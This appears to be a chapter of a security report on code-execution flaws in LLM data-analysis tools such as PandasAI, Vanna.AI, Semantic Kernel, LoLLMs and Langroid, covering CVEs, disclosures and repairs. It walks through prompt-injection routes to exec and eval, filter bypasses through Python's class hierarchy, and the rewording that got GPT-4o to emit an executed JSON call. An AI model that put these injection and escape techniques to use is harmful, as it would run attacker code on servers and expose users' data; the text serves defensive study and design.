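An outside researcher first reported the danger publicly on April 29, 2023, according to the timeline in NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*. Liu and colleagues then tested versions 0.8.0 and 0.8.1 and found three vulnerabilities:

| Identifier | What an attacker could do | What the attacker had to get past |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-39660 | Run any code | The prompt template and the filter |
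| CVE-2023-39661 | Run any code | The prompt template and the filter |
| CVE-2023-40976 | Read and write files | The prompt template |

The first two have a severity of 9.8. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023) covers version 0.8.0 and earlier, and links to the developers' repair, pull request 409. CVE-2023-39661 is a bypass of that repair. The developers had added a function called `_is_jailbreak` to detect attempts to escape, and Wiz's *CVE-2023-39661* explains that an attacker could defeat it by replacing a reference to the built-in `str` type with an empty string. Either one can serve as the starting point for the climb from an ordinary value to the rest of Python:

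```python
str.__base__              # object
"".__class__.__base__     # object
```

The bypass is GitHub issue 410. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one series, so this was the next item opened after the repair. The databases disagree about how long the flaw lasted. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023) lists version 0.9.1 and earlier as affected, while Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting pandasai package* (2023) lists every version, with no fix.

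The restrictions allowed generated code to read and write files, so an attacker could exploit CVE-2023-40976 without any trick involving Python's classes. Better detection of escape attempts would not have prevented this. The developers would have had to limit what the code could do with pandas, which they did not attempt until late in version 2.

### Getting past the template and the filter together

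Liu and colleagues compared three attacks on PandasAI. The first prompt contained code that could escape the filter but lacked persuasive wording to counter the diluting effect of PandasAI's long template, so the attack failed. The second had the persuasive wording but ordinary malicious code, which the filter stopped. The third combined the persuasive wording with the escaping code, and the code ran on the server.

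The comparison demonstrates each attack with only one example, so it gives no success rate. It does show that PandasAI was harder to attack than LangChain's agents, where a plain request was enough. Liu and colleagues therefore credit PandasAI's developers with good security awareness. The filter would have stopped a curious user who could talk to a chatbot but did not know Python well.

The filter offered much less protection against a prepared attacker. PandasAI is free to download, so an attacker can install the same version and test programs against the filter in private. The filter gives the same result every time, so a program that passes once will pass on any server with the same version and settings. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the model will return the program, and the attacker can ask repeatedly.

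### A feature that skipped the checks

In January 2024, a new record described a route that avoided the filter. PandasAI could generate a synthetic dataframe, a made-up table with the same structure as a real one. The model wrote the code for this too, but a separate component, `SDFCodeExecutor`, ran it. Wiz's *CVE-2024-23752* attributes the flaw to the lack of any checks in that component.

According to NVD's *CVE-2024-23752 Detail*, which covers versions through 1.5.17, an attacker could create a dataframe that described the desired Python code in English. The café's supplier could have done this with the shared spreadsheet, without asking PandasAI a question. GitLab's *CVE-2024-23752* (2024) notes that the developers had already tried to restrict code execution after CVE-2023-39660. They had protected one call to `exec` and then shipped another without the same protection. When the checks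 belong to a particular component, every new feature that runs generated code creates this risk.

### NVIDIA's reports and the repairs of 2024

The chipmaker NVIDIA has a red team, a group that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. During a routine review, it examined an internal data analysis tool built on PandasAI. The exchange with PandasAI's developers lasted more than seven months:

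| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27, 2024 | NVIDIA reported new flaws to the developers |
| July 16, 2024 | The developers released a repair for the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated |
| October 22, 2024 | NVIDIA asked the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers disclose flaws, to step in |
| November 20, 2024 | The developers confirmed their repair |
| November 25, 2024 | NVIDIA sent a new demonstration that still worked |
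| February 11, 2025 | CERT issued CVE-2024-12366 |

PandasAI's *Custom whitelisted dependencies* lists seven modules that generated code could use by default in version 2: pandas, numpy, matplotlib, seaborn, datetime, json and base64. It describes these libraries as "sandboxed", so that malicious code cannot run on the server, and warns that any library a developer adds is not.

NVIDIA showed that the default libraries were not safe either. Its program reached the operating system module through pandas, which had already imported it. The program disguised its command with base64, a module that encodes and decodes data as text. In the prompt, NVIDIA told the model that the work had already been done and asked it to return the supplied code.

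The developers' next releases targeted the parts of that demonstration. Version 2.2.10 blocked `os`, `io`, `chr` and `.b64decode`, according to the release notes reproduced by Safety. `chr` turns a number into a character, and `.b64decode` recovers text disguised with base64. Python has many other ways to build a name while a program runs, and another NVIDIA demonstration used arithmetic on bytes to do it. The attack was therefore still possible, but it required a longer program.

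Version 2.4.0 took a more promising approach. Safety's *Pandasai* describes it as restricting the permitted libraries to specific functions. An allowlist of this kind could have dealt with both the file functions in pandas and the modules that pandas imports. But NVIDIA's demonstration with byte arithmetic also defeated what appears to be this restriction. PandasAI kept the permitted names in an ordinary list that the generated program could change, so the program added the name it needed. A small wrapper around Python's `math` module has the same fault:

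```python
import math

class Limited:
    def __init__(self, library, allowed):
        self.library = library
        self.allowed = allowed

    def __getattr__(self, name):
        if name not in self.allowed:
            raise AttributeError(name)
        return getattr(self.library, name)

m = Limited(math, ["sqrt"])
m.allowed.append("floor")
m.floor(2.5)
```

The last line returns 2, although the developer permitted only `sqrt`. Hiding the list better would stop this program, but the list would still be an object in the same process as the code it restricts.

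NVIDIA tested this bypass with a stand-in for the model that always returned the same program. This tested the filter on its own, and the filter failed. The test did not measure how easily a real model would write the program.

### A second model and a choice of security levels

The developers also added a security agent in version 2.2.9. PandasAI's *Advanced Security Agent* describes a beta feature, possibly subject to a license, that checks whether a user's query could lead to malicious code. NVIDIA considers such checks a useful extra layer that attackers can still bypass. An attacker now has to find wording that gets past two models, which will usually take more attempts. Checking the query also seems unlikely to catch an instruction in a table cell.

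The CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) says that the controls in PandasAI 2.4.3 and earlier could not distinguish legitimate from malicious input. It credits five members of NVIDIA's team, including Kai Greshake, who had helped introduce indirect prompt injection two years earlier.

In response, Sinaptik AI added a security setting that lets developers choose among three levels of checking. "Standard" is the default and is meant for most uses, "advanced" is for stricter requirements, and "none" turns the security features off. None of the levels moves the code out of the application's process.

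### The Docker sandbox

Sinaptik AI also released a sandbox that runs the generated code in a Docker container. This was the first change that could prevent attackers from reaching the application's server, rather than only making it harder. According to PandasAI's *Privacy & Security*, the container has no network access, limits the use of computing resources and protects the file system. If those limits hold, malicious code that passes every source-code check still cannot read the application's access keys or connect to the attacker's machine. It can still give a false answer about the table, because the code needs access to the table to answer questions about it.

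Containers also have weaknesses. NVIDIA rates a Docker sandbox on the application's machine as medium risk, compared with high risk for no sandbox and low risk for a separate machine. But a container's protection does not depend on recognizing every dangerous Python expression.

To use the sandbox, a developer must install a separate package, have Docker running, start the sandbox in the application's code and pass it to PandasAI with the question. PandasAI "strongly" recommends the sandbox for public applications, production systems, untrusted input, sensitive data and systems that serve several customers. That list covers nearly every application that runs on a server. The main use it leaves out is analysis of harmless data on a personal computer, where a compulsory container would be a nuisance.

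### What version 3 does by default

A developer who skips these steps in version 3 gets less protection than PandasAI offered in 2023. YLChen-007's *Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor* traces how generated code reaches `exec` in the new version. PandasAI's developers had removed the syntax-tree checks, including the ban on dangerous imports, as they moved toward Docker. But the agent's `sandbox` parameter defaults to `None`, so PandasAI passes the program straight to `exec` unless the developer supplies a sandbox.

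The reduced set of built-ins has gone too. PandasAI gives the program a dictionary that contains pandas, numpy and a plotting library but has no entry for built-in functions. When that entry is missing, Python supplies the full set:

```python
exec("print(len([42, 57]))", {})                      # 2
exec("print(len([42, 57]))", {"__builtins__": {}})    # NameError
```

An attacker therefore no longer needs the second half of the combined attack from 2023, because an ordinary import statement works. The only remaining obstacle is that the model may refuse to generate the code.

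YLChen-007's demonstration used a test server built to reproduce this code path, and the attacker's message was already Python. The demonstration confirms that PandasAI's default settings do not restrict the code, but it does not measure how often a current model would write such code when asked.

Eric-b submitted the finding to a vulnerability database on March 12 (*Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, 2026), and it became CVE-2026-4998 on March 28. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) states that someone contacted Sinaptik AI early and received no response, whereas NVIDIA had thanked the developers for their responsiveness a year earlier. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) lists no fix or workaround from the company, although passing in the Docker sandbox would avoid the direct call to `exec`.

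INCIBE rates the flaw 7.3 under CVSS version 3 and 5.5 under version 4. The two code execution flaws from 2023 each scored 9.8, even though an attacker then had to bypass a filter as well as get the model to generate malicious code.

Sinaptik AI could argue, as LangChain did about PALChain, that running code is the library's purpose and that its documentation explains the risk. Its case is stronger than LangChain's in one respect, because it supplies a sandbox. But PandasAI's documentation for agents calls the sandbox an "additional layer of security", although version 3 has no other layer around the Python code by default. LangChain's agents also raise an error until the developer accepts the danger, whereas an application using PandasAI answers questions normally, with no error, if the developer forgets the sandbox.

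Version 3 kept a check on database queries, but that check also has an open vulnerability report. According to vuln.today, CVE-2026-4997 affects versions up to 3.0.0 and lets an attacker read files by manipulating the function that checks whether a query is safe.

Automated advice may lead developers to adopt the weaker default. Safety's *pandasai* page lists versions before 2.4.2 as vulnerable to CVE-2024-12366 and names 3.0.0 as the "latest secure version". A developer who upgrades on that advice and does not set up Docker loses the old filter, which NVIDIA could bypass, and runs generated code unfiltered.

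## Vanna.AI and charts drawn by generated code

Vanna.AI is an open-source Python library that answers questions about the data in a database. It prompts a language model to write an SQL query and runs the query to get a table. Before version 2, it then prompted the model for Python code to chart the table and ran that code with `exec`. This code only affected how the result looked, because the database had already done the calculation, whereas PandasAI needs generated Python to work out its answers.

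### Five steps from question to chart

Suppose the café's owner moves the sales figures into a database and asks how many cups the café sold each day. Vanna's *Hardening Guide* lists the steps that the library's built-in web application follows:

1. `generate_sql` sends the question to the model, which writes a query.
2. `is_sql_valid` checks whether the query should run.
3. `run_sql` runs the query and returns the result as a pandas dataframe.
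4. `generate_plotly_code` calls the model again, this time for Python code that uses the charting library Plotly.
5. `get_plotly_figure` runs that code and returns the chart.

Developers who write their own application can call a single function, `ask`, which takes a question and does much the same work.

*When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from the software security company JFrog, describes its researchers' surprise at finding the problem in the charts when they had expected a disastrous SQL injection. Most security reviewers would probably start with the SQL too, since a model that writes database queries is an obvious danger. The chart step was easy to overlook because the `visualize` setting of `ask` is `True` by default. A developer who wanted only a table still got the second model call and the call to `exec` unless they turned the setting off.

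Vanna did not restrict the program. It gave the program the dataframe, two Plotly modules, and all the global names from Vanna's own source file. Those names included Python's built-in functions, so an ordinary import statement worked. When the program finished, Vanna looked for a variable named `fig` and displayed the chart in it. A program could therefore draw the correct chart and also do something else, and the owner would see only the chart.

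### What the chart prompt contained

Vanna assembled the prompt for the chart from four pieces of text:

| Text | Part of the prompt | Who or what determined it |
|---|---|---|
| The question | System message | The user |
| The SQL query | System message | The model, in response to the question |
| Column names and data types | System message | The database and the query |
| A request for Plotly code without explanations | User message | Vanna's developers |

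Vanna mistakenly put the user's words in the higher-ranking system message and its own instructions in the user message. LangChain's newer dataframe agents make a mistake similar to the first by placing table rows in the system message.

The chart prompt left out the rows of the result, so a note that a supplier planted in a database row would not reach it, although a note in a column name would. The main danger was direct injection by anyone who could ask a question. According to JFrog, developers could offer Vanna through a web application or a Slack bot, so the people able to ask questions might be a whole company or the public.

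### Getting a question past the SQL stage

To get past the SQL stage, an attacker's question had to make the model write valid SQL. JFrog's first question told the model to disregard its instructions and laugh. The model did so, but Vanna sent the reply to the database as a query, and the database returned a syntax error.

A valid query does not have to read any data:

```sql
SELECT 'good morning'
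```

The database returns whatever words are in the quotation marks. JFrog's researchers asked the model for a query of this kind and put an instruction inside the quotation marks. The instruction, meant for the later chart step, was to begin every answer with a certain line of Python. At the SQL stage, the model copied the instruction into the query as text, and the database accepted it. Vanna then inserted both the question and the query into the chart prompt, so the instruction appeared there twice. The model put the line at the top of its Plotly program, and Vanna ran the program, which listed the files in the server's current folder.

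A stricter check on the SQL would probably have missed this attack, because the query changed nothing and read no tables. A read-only database account would not have helped either, since the harmful code ran in Python on the application's server.

Tong Liu, first author of the study that traced LangChain's agents to `exec`, found the flaw independently. SC Media's *Vanna AI prompt injection vulnerability enables RCE* identifies Liu as a doctoral student at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Liu's demonstration, reproduced in Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package, versions [0,]* (2024), handled the SQL stage differently. Liu asked for an ordinary description of the database and added a rule that applied only when the model was writing Python, so the model could ignore it while writing SQL. Vanna then copied the same question into the chart prompt, where the rule applied.

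### Why the prompt's instructions did not help

Vanna's prompts contained little that an attacker had to override, although JFrog presents the attack as a way around "pre-prompting", the fixed instructions that developers add to a user's text. The SQL instructions were to write a valid query and use the most relevant tables, and the chart instructions were to return only Python code. Neither set prohibited opening files or running system commands. JFrog's extra line was Python at the start of a Python program, so the model could add it and still follow the instructions. The researchers chose this approach so that they would not have to get rid of Vanna's guidelines.

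An explicit ban in the system prompt might have made the attack fail more often, but neither a system prompt nor a model's tendency to refuse is a security boundary. JFrog recommends checking the model's output and running the code in a sandbox instead.

JFrog calls this kind of attack "integrated" prompt injection, because the application acts on the model's output, and uses "isolated" for attacks that affect only text. Neither JFrog nor Liu reported how often their questions worked, and both used models from 2024. Their demonstrations show that an attacker's code could reach `exec`, but not how likely a current model is to output that code.

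### One flaw with scores of 8.1 and 9.8

JFrog's finding became CVE-2024-5565 on May 31, 2024, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail* (2024). Liu reported the flaw through Huntr, which pays researchers for finding vulnerabilities, and it became CVE-2024-5826 on June 27. Both records describe how a question passed to `ask` can control the code Vanna executes.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) lists a severity of 8.1, while GCVE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) lists 9.8. Both ratings describe an attack that works over a network, needs no account or help from another user, and can do serious damage. They differ only on attack complexity, which is high in JFrog's record (CVE-2024-5565) and low in Liu's (CVE-2024-5826).

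For a flaw of this type, version 3 of CVSS adds a number for impact to a number for ease of exploitation and rounds the total up to one decimal place. The impact is about 5.87 in both records. Ease of exploitation is a product of several factors, one of which is 0.77 for low complexity and 0.44 for high:

```
Low complexity:   5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8
High complexity:  5.87 + 2.22 = 8.09, rounded up to 8.1
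```

High complexity means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Prompt injection partly fits this definition, because the model has to write a valid query and then include the attacker's line. But an attacker who can ask questions freely can retry until both happen, which favors a low complexity rating and therefore the higher score. CVSS has no complexity value for an attack that works only some of the time, so each assessor had to choose between low and high.

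Version 4 of CVSS rates the difficulty of an attack separately from the conditions it needs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-561* (2026) gives JFrog's record a version 4 score of 9.2, with low complexity and certain conditions required. The same record is rated "high" under version 3 and "critical" under version 4.

### A guide in place of a repair

Vanna's maintainers responded to JFrog's report with the hardening guide. The guide warns that `generate_plotly_code` can produce any Python code. It advises developers who expose the function to users to use a sandboxed environment, but does not recommend a particular one.

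The guide also offers a much simpler solution, which is to replace `generate_plotly_code` with a function that returns an empty string. If `MyVanna` is the application's existing Vanna class, this takes three lines:

```python
class FixedCharts(MyVanna):
    def generate_plotly_code(self, *args, **kwargs):
        return ""
```

Vanna then has no generated program to run and draws the chart using fixed rules. The café owner would still get a chart of daily sales, though perhaps not the type the model would have chosen.

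The maintainers could have made this the default, or set `visualize` to `False`. According to the guide, the default settings are meant for getting a personal assistant running quickly. That is reasonable for a developer working alone, but the same defaults applied to public applications, and a developer who never read the guide had no protection. LangChain could argue that PALChain had to run code to work, whereas Vanna already had a way to draw charts without running any.

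Vulnerability databases recorded no fix. Snyk lists every version of Vanna as affected, with "no fixed version", and GitLab's entry still had no solution in May 2026. OSV gives 0.5.5 as the last affected version for JFrog's record, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-562* (2026) gives 0.6.2 for Liu's, but neither entry names a fix. Those were probably the newest versions when the reports came in. A scanner that relied on these version limits would not flag later releases, even though nobody had reported a fix.

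### Vanna 2.0 and the old code inside it

Vanna 2.0, released in November 2025, is a complete rewrite in which an agent chooses among tools and the library checks each user's permissions. The new charting tool avoids the flaw, but the package still contains the old code that calls `exec`.

According to Vanna's *Built-in Tools*, the model gives the new tool, `VisualizeDataTool`, a file name and a chart type rather than a program, and can add the columns to plot and a title. Vanna's *Custom Charts* shows charts as structured descriptions for Plotly or Vega-Lite, another charting system. Both pages carry a notice that a language model wrote them as placeholder text and that they may be inaccurate.

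Version 2.0 also has tools for writing files and running Python files, so an agent with both can again write and run a program. Vanna describes the Python tool as sandboxed, but the example in its documentation sets up only local file system access, without a container or separate machine. The documentation advises developers to consider restricting the tool to administrators. Developers have to add this tool themselves, whereas the old chart step was on by default.

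The old code is in a folder called `legacy`. In March 2026, *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution* (Goku, 2026) reported that generated Plotly code could still reach `exec` and run commands on the host. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4511* (2026) lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 as affected and states that the vendor did not respond. It rates the flaw 6.3, assuming that an attacker needs an account and can do only limited damage. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with a report of arbitrary commands on the host.

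An application on version 2.0 may still be exposed, depending on how it uses the old code. Vanna's *Migration Guide* describes an adapter that connects an existing Vanna object to the new agent. The adapter gives the agent tools for running SQL and for saving and finding past examples, but the guide lists no tool for generating chart code. An application that uses only the adapter therefore probably avoids the flaw, but one that still calls the old `ask` function is exposed.

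The query step also has a recorded flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4513* (2026) describes SQL injection through `ask` in the same versions, so reviewers who started with the SQL had reason to worry about it.

The owner of Vanna's GitHub repository archived it on March 29, 2026, eight days after both records appeared. Archiving makes a repository read-only, so a fix there is unlikely.

### Describing a chart as data

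A chart needs much less freedom than a calculation. Once the database has returned a table, the model only has to choose a type of chart and say which columns to use. For the café, its whole reply could be:

```json
{"kind": "bar", "x": "day", "y": "cups"}
```

The application's developer writes the code that draws it:

```python
import json
import plotly.express as px

CHARTS = {"bar": px.bar, "line": px.line}

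def draw(df, reply):
    spec = json.loads(reply)
    kind, x, y = spec["kind"], spec["x"], spec["y"]
    if kind not in CHARTS or x not in df.columns or y not in df.columns:
        raise ValueError("not allowed")
    return CHARTS[kind](df, x=x, y=y)
```

`json.loads` reads the reply as data. The function then accepts only two chart types and only columns that exist in the table. An injected instruction could still produce a misleading chart or an error message, but it could not open a file, because nothing in the reply runs as Python code. Reading the reply with `eval` instead would remove this protection.

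Several products work similarly. The Python library RactoGateway looks up the requested chart type in a fixed list, raises an error if the type is missing, and otherwise draws the chart with its own Plotly code. The assistant in GoodData's *Data Visualization Skill* chooses among seven formats, including a plain table and a headline figure, and validates the definition before using it. Wren AI's *Chart generation* describes a service that also turns questions into SQL, but returns charts as descriptions for Vega-Lite or Apache ECharts, a similar system.

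Accepting a full charting language from a model takes more care than accepting three fields. A Vega-Lite description, for instance, can contain formulas and name a web address to load data from. An application that accepts whole descriptions should reject the features it does not need.

Fixed chart types also cannot meet some requests, such as an unusual layout or a chart that combines several kinds of plot. The tool described in Alation's *Generate Chart Tool* uses a structured description where possible and a code snippet for charts that the description cannot express. Only those charts require isolated code execution, so a developer who can do without them can remove `exec` from the chart step.

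## Model-supplied values evaluated as expressions

Some frameworks prompt the model for a simple value, such as the name of a city, then insert it into a Python expression and pass the expression to `eval`. An attacker who can influence the value may be able to run code on the server, even though the framework didn't request code. A model that returns only a chart type and two column names can't run code on the server if the application treats them as data.

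This variant is easier to miss than a chain that prompts the model for Python, because the prompt doesn't mention code and the model's reply looks like a search query.

### A hotel search in Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a detailed account of CVE-2026-26030, a flaw that its security researchers found in the framework. They demonstrated it on a small agent that finds hotels.

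The agent keeps its hotel records in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store. A vector store holds each record with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that a search can find records close in meaning to the question. This store keeps everything in the application's memory, with no separate database. The developer gives the model a tool called `search_hotels`, which has a `city` parameter.

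A request for hotels in Paris goes through these steps:

1. The model asks to call `search_hotels` with the city "Paris".
2. Semantic Kernel writes a filter for that city, as text.
3. It checks the text and turns it into a function with `eval`.
4. It applies the function to the hotels and keeps those that match.
5. It ranks the remaining hotels by comparing embeddings.

The filter for Paris is one line:

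```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

In Python, `lambda` defines a small function without a name. This one takes a record, `x`, and compares its city with `'Paris'`. Semantic Kernel supplied the whole line except the word "Paris", which came from the model.

### What a quotation mark does

Semantic Kernel put quotation marks around the city but did not check whether the city contained any of its own. An honest user could have broken the search by asking for hotels in the Italian city of L'Aquila:

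```python
lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'
```

Python reads the apostrophe as the end of the text, cannot interpret what follows and raises a syntax error.

An attacker would choose a "city" that is still valid Python after the closing mark. A harmless example is `' or 6 * 7 or '`, which produces this filter:

```python
lambda x: x.city == '' or 6 * 7 or ''
```

The first quotation mark in the supplied text closes the one that Semantic Kernel opened, so the filter compares the hotel's city with an empty string. That comparison is false for any real hotel, so Python evaluates the next part, which gives 42. Python treats any nonzero number as true, so the filter keeps every hotel. The final `or '` is there only to pair with Semantic Kernel's closing quotation mark.

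`eval` only creates the function from the line. The sum runs later, each time Semantic Kernel applies the function to a hotel.

Microsoft's researchers used the same structure but replaced the sum with code that started a program. A single prompt opened the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent. The attack required a way to influence the agent's input and a search tool that used the In-Memory Vector Store with its default filter. The published example used a local model, and Microsoft gives no success rate, so the example shows that the attack can work but not how likely a leading commercial model is to pass such a strange city name to the search tool.

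### SQL injection with a model in between

Microsoft compares the flaw to the early days of web security, when applications put users' input straight into database queries. A hotel website might have built its query like this:

```python
query = "SELECT name FROM hotels WHERE city = '" + city + "'"
```

Here too, a quotation mark in the city value ends the quoted text early, and the database parses the rest as part of the query. In both cases, the developer joins trusted and untrusted text into one string, and the program that parses it can't distinguish the two.

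An SQL injection is normally limited to what the database and its account allow, whereas injected Python runs inside the application with all of its permissions. Two flaws in Spring AI, a Java framework, illustrate the difference. In Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026), the framework translated search filters into the query languages of various vector stores without properly escaping them, so an attacker could alter the query. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) describes a filter that the framework evaluated in Spring's own expression language, which let an attacker run arbitrary code.

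SimpleVectorStore, like the store in Semantic Kernel, keeps its records in memory, which is probably why both use a general-purpose evaluator. A separate database comes with a query language, but an in-memory store has none, and an evaluator is a quick substitute.

In the hotel agent, the attack also depends on the model copying an odd string into the `city` parameter without correcting its punctuation or refusing. This makes it less reliable than an attack on a website, where the attacker's text reaches the query exactly as typed. But developers may also be less careful, because the value seems to come from their own application. Microsoft advises treating any tool parameter that the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it. This includes file paths, which were the problem in a second Semantic Kernel flaw that Microsoft describes.

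### Three checks before `eval`

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated the danger. Before evaluating a filter, the framework parsed it into a syntax tree and applied two checks. It then ran the filter under a third restriction:

1. The text had to be a single lambda expression, which ruled out import statements and class definitions.
2. No name or attribute in it could be on a blocklist, which included `eval`, `exec`, `open` and `__import__`.
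3. Python's built-in functions were absent when the filter ran.

The first check did not stop the attack because Semantic Kernel wrote the `lambda x:` part itself, so every injected city value was inside a valid lambda and passed. A lambda cannot contain statements, but it can contain function calls, which were all the researchers needed.

The second check failed because the blocklist was incomplete. Microsoft names four missing entries: the attribute that holds a class's name, the class that Python uses to import its built-in modules, that class's method for loading a module, and the function that runs a system command. The blocklist must also have missed the ordinary attributes that the researchers' code used to move through Python's class hierarchy.

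Removing the built-in functions made no difference because the code never called one by name. It started from an empty tuple, a list-like value, and followed links between objects, as described earlier for the number 5. Microsoft writes the empty tuple as `tuple()`, but presumably means the literal `()`, because the name `tuple` is removed with the other built-ins.

Microsoft also describes a fourth weakness, which its researchers did not need. The blocklist applied to names and attributes but not to text in square brackets. Microsoft's example is writing `obj['__class__']` instead of `obj.__class__`. This would fail on most Python objects, because brackets look up items rather than attributes. But Python keeps many objects' attributes in dictionaries, which brackets can read, so this syntax could still get past the blocklist.

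All three checks also came too late, because the city was already part of the filter when the framework parsed it. A filter for an ordinary city contains one comparison, while the filter with the sum contains three alternatives joined by `or`. But developers might also have good reason to use `or` in filters they write themselves, and the finished text did not show whether an `or` came from the developer or the model.

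### Four layers, three of them allowlists

Microsoft lists four layers of protection in the repaired version, 1.39.4:

| What the layer examines | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of syntax | Allowlist | Accepts only safe constructs, such as comparisons, `and`/`or` logic, arithmetic and literals |
| Function calls | Allowlist | Accepts only calls to functions considered safe |
| Attributes | Blocklist | Rejects attributes that lead through the class hierarchy, such as `__class__` and `__subclasses__` |
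| Names that stand alone | Allowlist | Accepts only the lambda's own parameter, such as `x` |

The last layer allows only the name `x`, so it rejects `os`, `eval` and `type` without having to list them. It does not block `()`, the researchers' starting point, but the second and third layers block the steps that followed.

Attributes are harder to put on an allowlist, since record fields such as `city` are themselves attributes and differ between applications. Semantic Kernel could still have accepted only the fields each application defines. The remaining blocklist is less of a weakness than the old one, because an attacker who can read a dangerous attribute missing from it usually needs a function call to do anything with that attribute, and the second layer restricts calls.

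The fix seems to have come in stages. According to release notes reproduced by NewReleases, version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, which probably refers to the change from a blocklist to allowlists. Miggo says the code change for 1.39.4 added the attribute blocklist. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* dates that release to February 10, 2026, nine days before the CVE record appeared with a severity of 9.9. Microsoft (2026) also lists a code change on March 12 as a further "refinement" of the filter.

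Version 1.39.4 stops the researchers' attack, but the four layers do not prevent the injection. The filter with `6 * 7` contains only a comparison, `or`, a multiplication, literals and the name `x`. As Microsoft describes the layers, all four would accept this filter, and the search would return every hotel.

A separate change deals with this. Microsoft (2025) had rewritten the code for vector stores in June 2025, and a later version of the file that builds the filter inserts the city with Python's `repr` function. `repr` returns a value as Python source text and chooses or escapes the quotation marks so that the text stays in one piece:

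```python
lambda x: x.city == "L'Aquila"
lambda x: x.city == "' or 6 * 7 or '"
```

The first filter now matches hotels in L'Aquila. The second treats its entire value as a city name and matches nothing. Escaping the value this way is a more fundamental fix than Microsoft's four layers, which don't include it. The layers are still useful for filters that reach the store by another route.

Returning every hotel is harmless, but the same trick could expose one customer's records to another where a filter keeps them separate. Semantic Kernel limits the damage by combining multiple filters with "and", so a separate filter written by the developer would still apply.

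GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives a blunter workaround for developers who can't upgrade, which is not to use the In-Memory Vector Store in production.

### A permission check that ran code

Semantic Kernel at least checked its filter. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a tool with no such checks while testing AgentFuzz, their program for finding flaws of this kind in agents. Their paper, *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, presents the tool in simplified form and does not name the product, although its developers have fixed the flaw.

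The agent had three tools, one of which searched documents in the search engine Elasticsearch and was supposed to check the user's permissions. The model chose a tool and supplied a string for it. If the string contained the words `source_doc`, the permission-check tool split it at the colon and evaluated the next part:

```python
if "source_doc" in content:
    return eval(content.split(':')[1])
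```

In a harmless demonstration, the researchers asked for a document search for `source_doc:print(1)`. The model picked the right tool and copied the string, and the server ran `print(1)`. The attacker didn't need a quotation mark to break out of a quoted string, because the tool evaluated the text after the colon directly. The evaluated code could also use Python's built-in functions.

The request also looked like normal use of the agent, so the model was unlikely to refuse it. A more destructive string might have made a refusal more likely.

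The developers probably used `eval` to turn text into a Python value, such as a list of document numbers. Python has a safer function for that purpose:

```python
import ast

ast.literal_eval("[3, 7]")      # [3, 7]
ast.literal_eval("print(1)")    # ValueError
```

`literal_eval` accepts numbers, text, lists and similar literals, and rejects function calls. Like the small arithmetic language described earlier, it still needs a limit on the length of its input.

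### A calculator that ran a displayed example

LoLLMs is an application that gives users one interface to many language models. Its system prompt told the model about a function named `calculate`, which took one parameter, a string called `expression`. To use it, the model had to include a block of JSON (a text format for structured data) in its reply:

```json
{"function_name": "calculate",
 "function_parameters": {"expression": "6 * 7"}}
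```

LoLLMs found the block, looked up the function and passed the expression to `eval`. It removed Python's built-in functions and allowed only names from the `math` module, much as LangChain had done for LLMMathChain. Reiner (2024) bypassed this protection in *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, a report for the security company CyberArk. The expression used what Reiner calls a known trick, starting from an empty tuple to reach Python's importing class. Microsoft's researchers later took the same route in Semantic Kernel. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6982* (2025) lists LoLLMs 9.8 as affected and 9.10 as fixed.

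The harder part was getting the model, which Reiner identifies as GPT-4o, to output the expression. Reiner first asked it to calculate the expression, but it did not call the function. It also declined a direct request to output the JSON block. Reiner then asked for help formatting some JSON, and the model returned a formatted block, which LoLLMs executed.

LoLLMs treated any suitable JSON block in the reply as a function call, including blocks marked as plain JSON and blocks with no label. It could not distinguish a call from an example the model was showing the user. Langflow's CSV agent had a similar weakness, because two lines of text in the right format were enough to start a tool. Many model providers now return tool calls separately from the text of the reply, so that text can no longer be mistaken for a call. This separation would not have made the calculator safe, because an attacker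 could still have persuaded the model to make a real call.

Reiner tried each wording on one model in 2024, so the three attempts are weak evidence of how today's models would respond. The escape from `eval` does not depend on the model. Reiner described it in October 2024, eight months before Microsoft released the version of Semantic Kernel that introduced lambda filters.

### A field that holds a calculation

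Langroid, another Python framework, has the model write something closer to code. Its `LanceDocChatAgent` answers questions about a collection of documents. For each question, the model fills in a structured object called `QueryPlan`, whose `dataframe_calc` field holds a calculation to perform on the retrieved documents. For a collection of hotel records, this field might contain `df["price"].mean()`.

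Langroid passed the contents of one `QueryPlan` field to `compute_from_docs`, which evaluated them with pandas' `eval`, although developers would usually expect a named field to hold data. OSV's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) records that an attacker might use the field to run commands on the host, and rates the severity at 8.1.

Version 0.53.15 added warnings and a filter for what OSV calls "the most common attack vectors", which implies that others may remain. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) links to the code change, as does GitLab's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), which covers a similar flaw in Langroid's table agent, so the change seems to have been meant to fix both.

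The bypass came in 2026. One of the filter's functions returned `False` for an invalid value when it should have raised an error. Without an error to stop it, the calling code went ahead with the evaluation. NVD's *CVE-2026-25481 Detail* adds that the filter also did not restrict double-underscore attributes such as `__globals__`, so an attacker could start from a permitted dataframe method and reach Python's built-in functions. Langroid fixed this in version 0.59.32.

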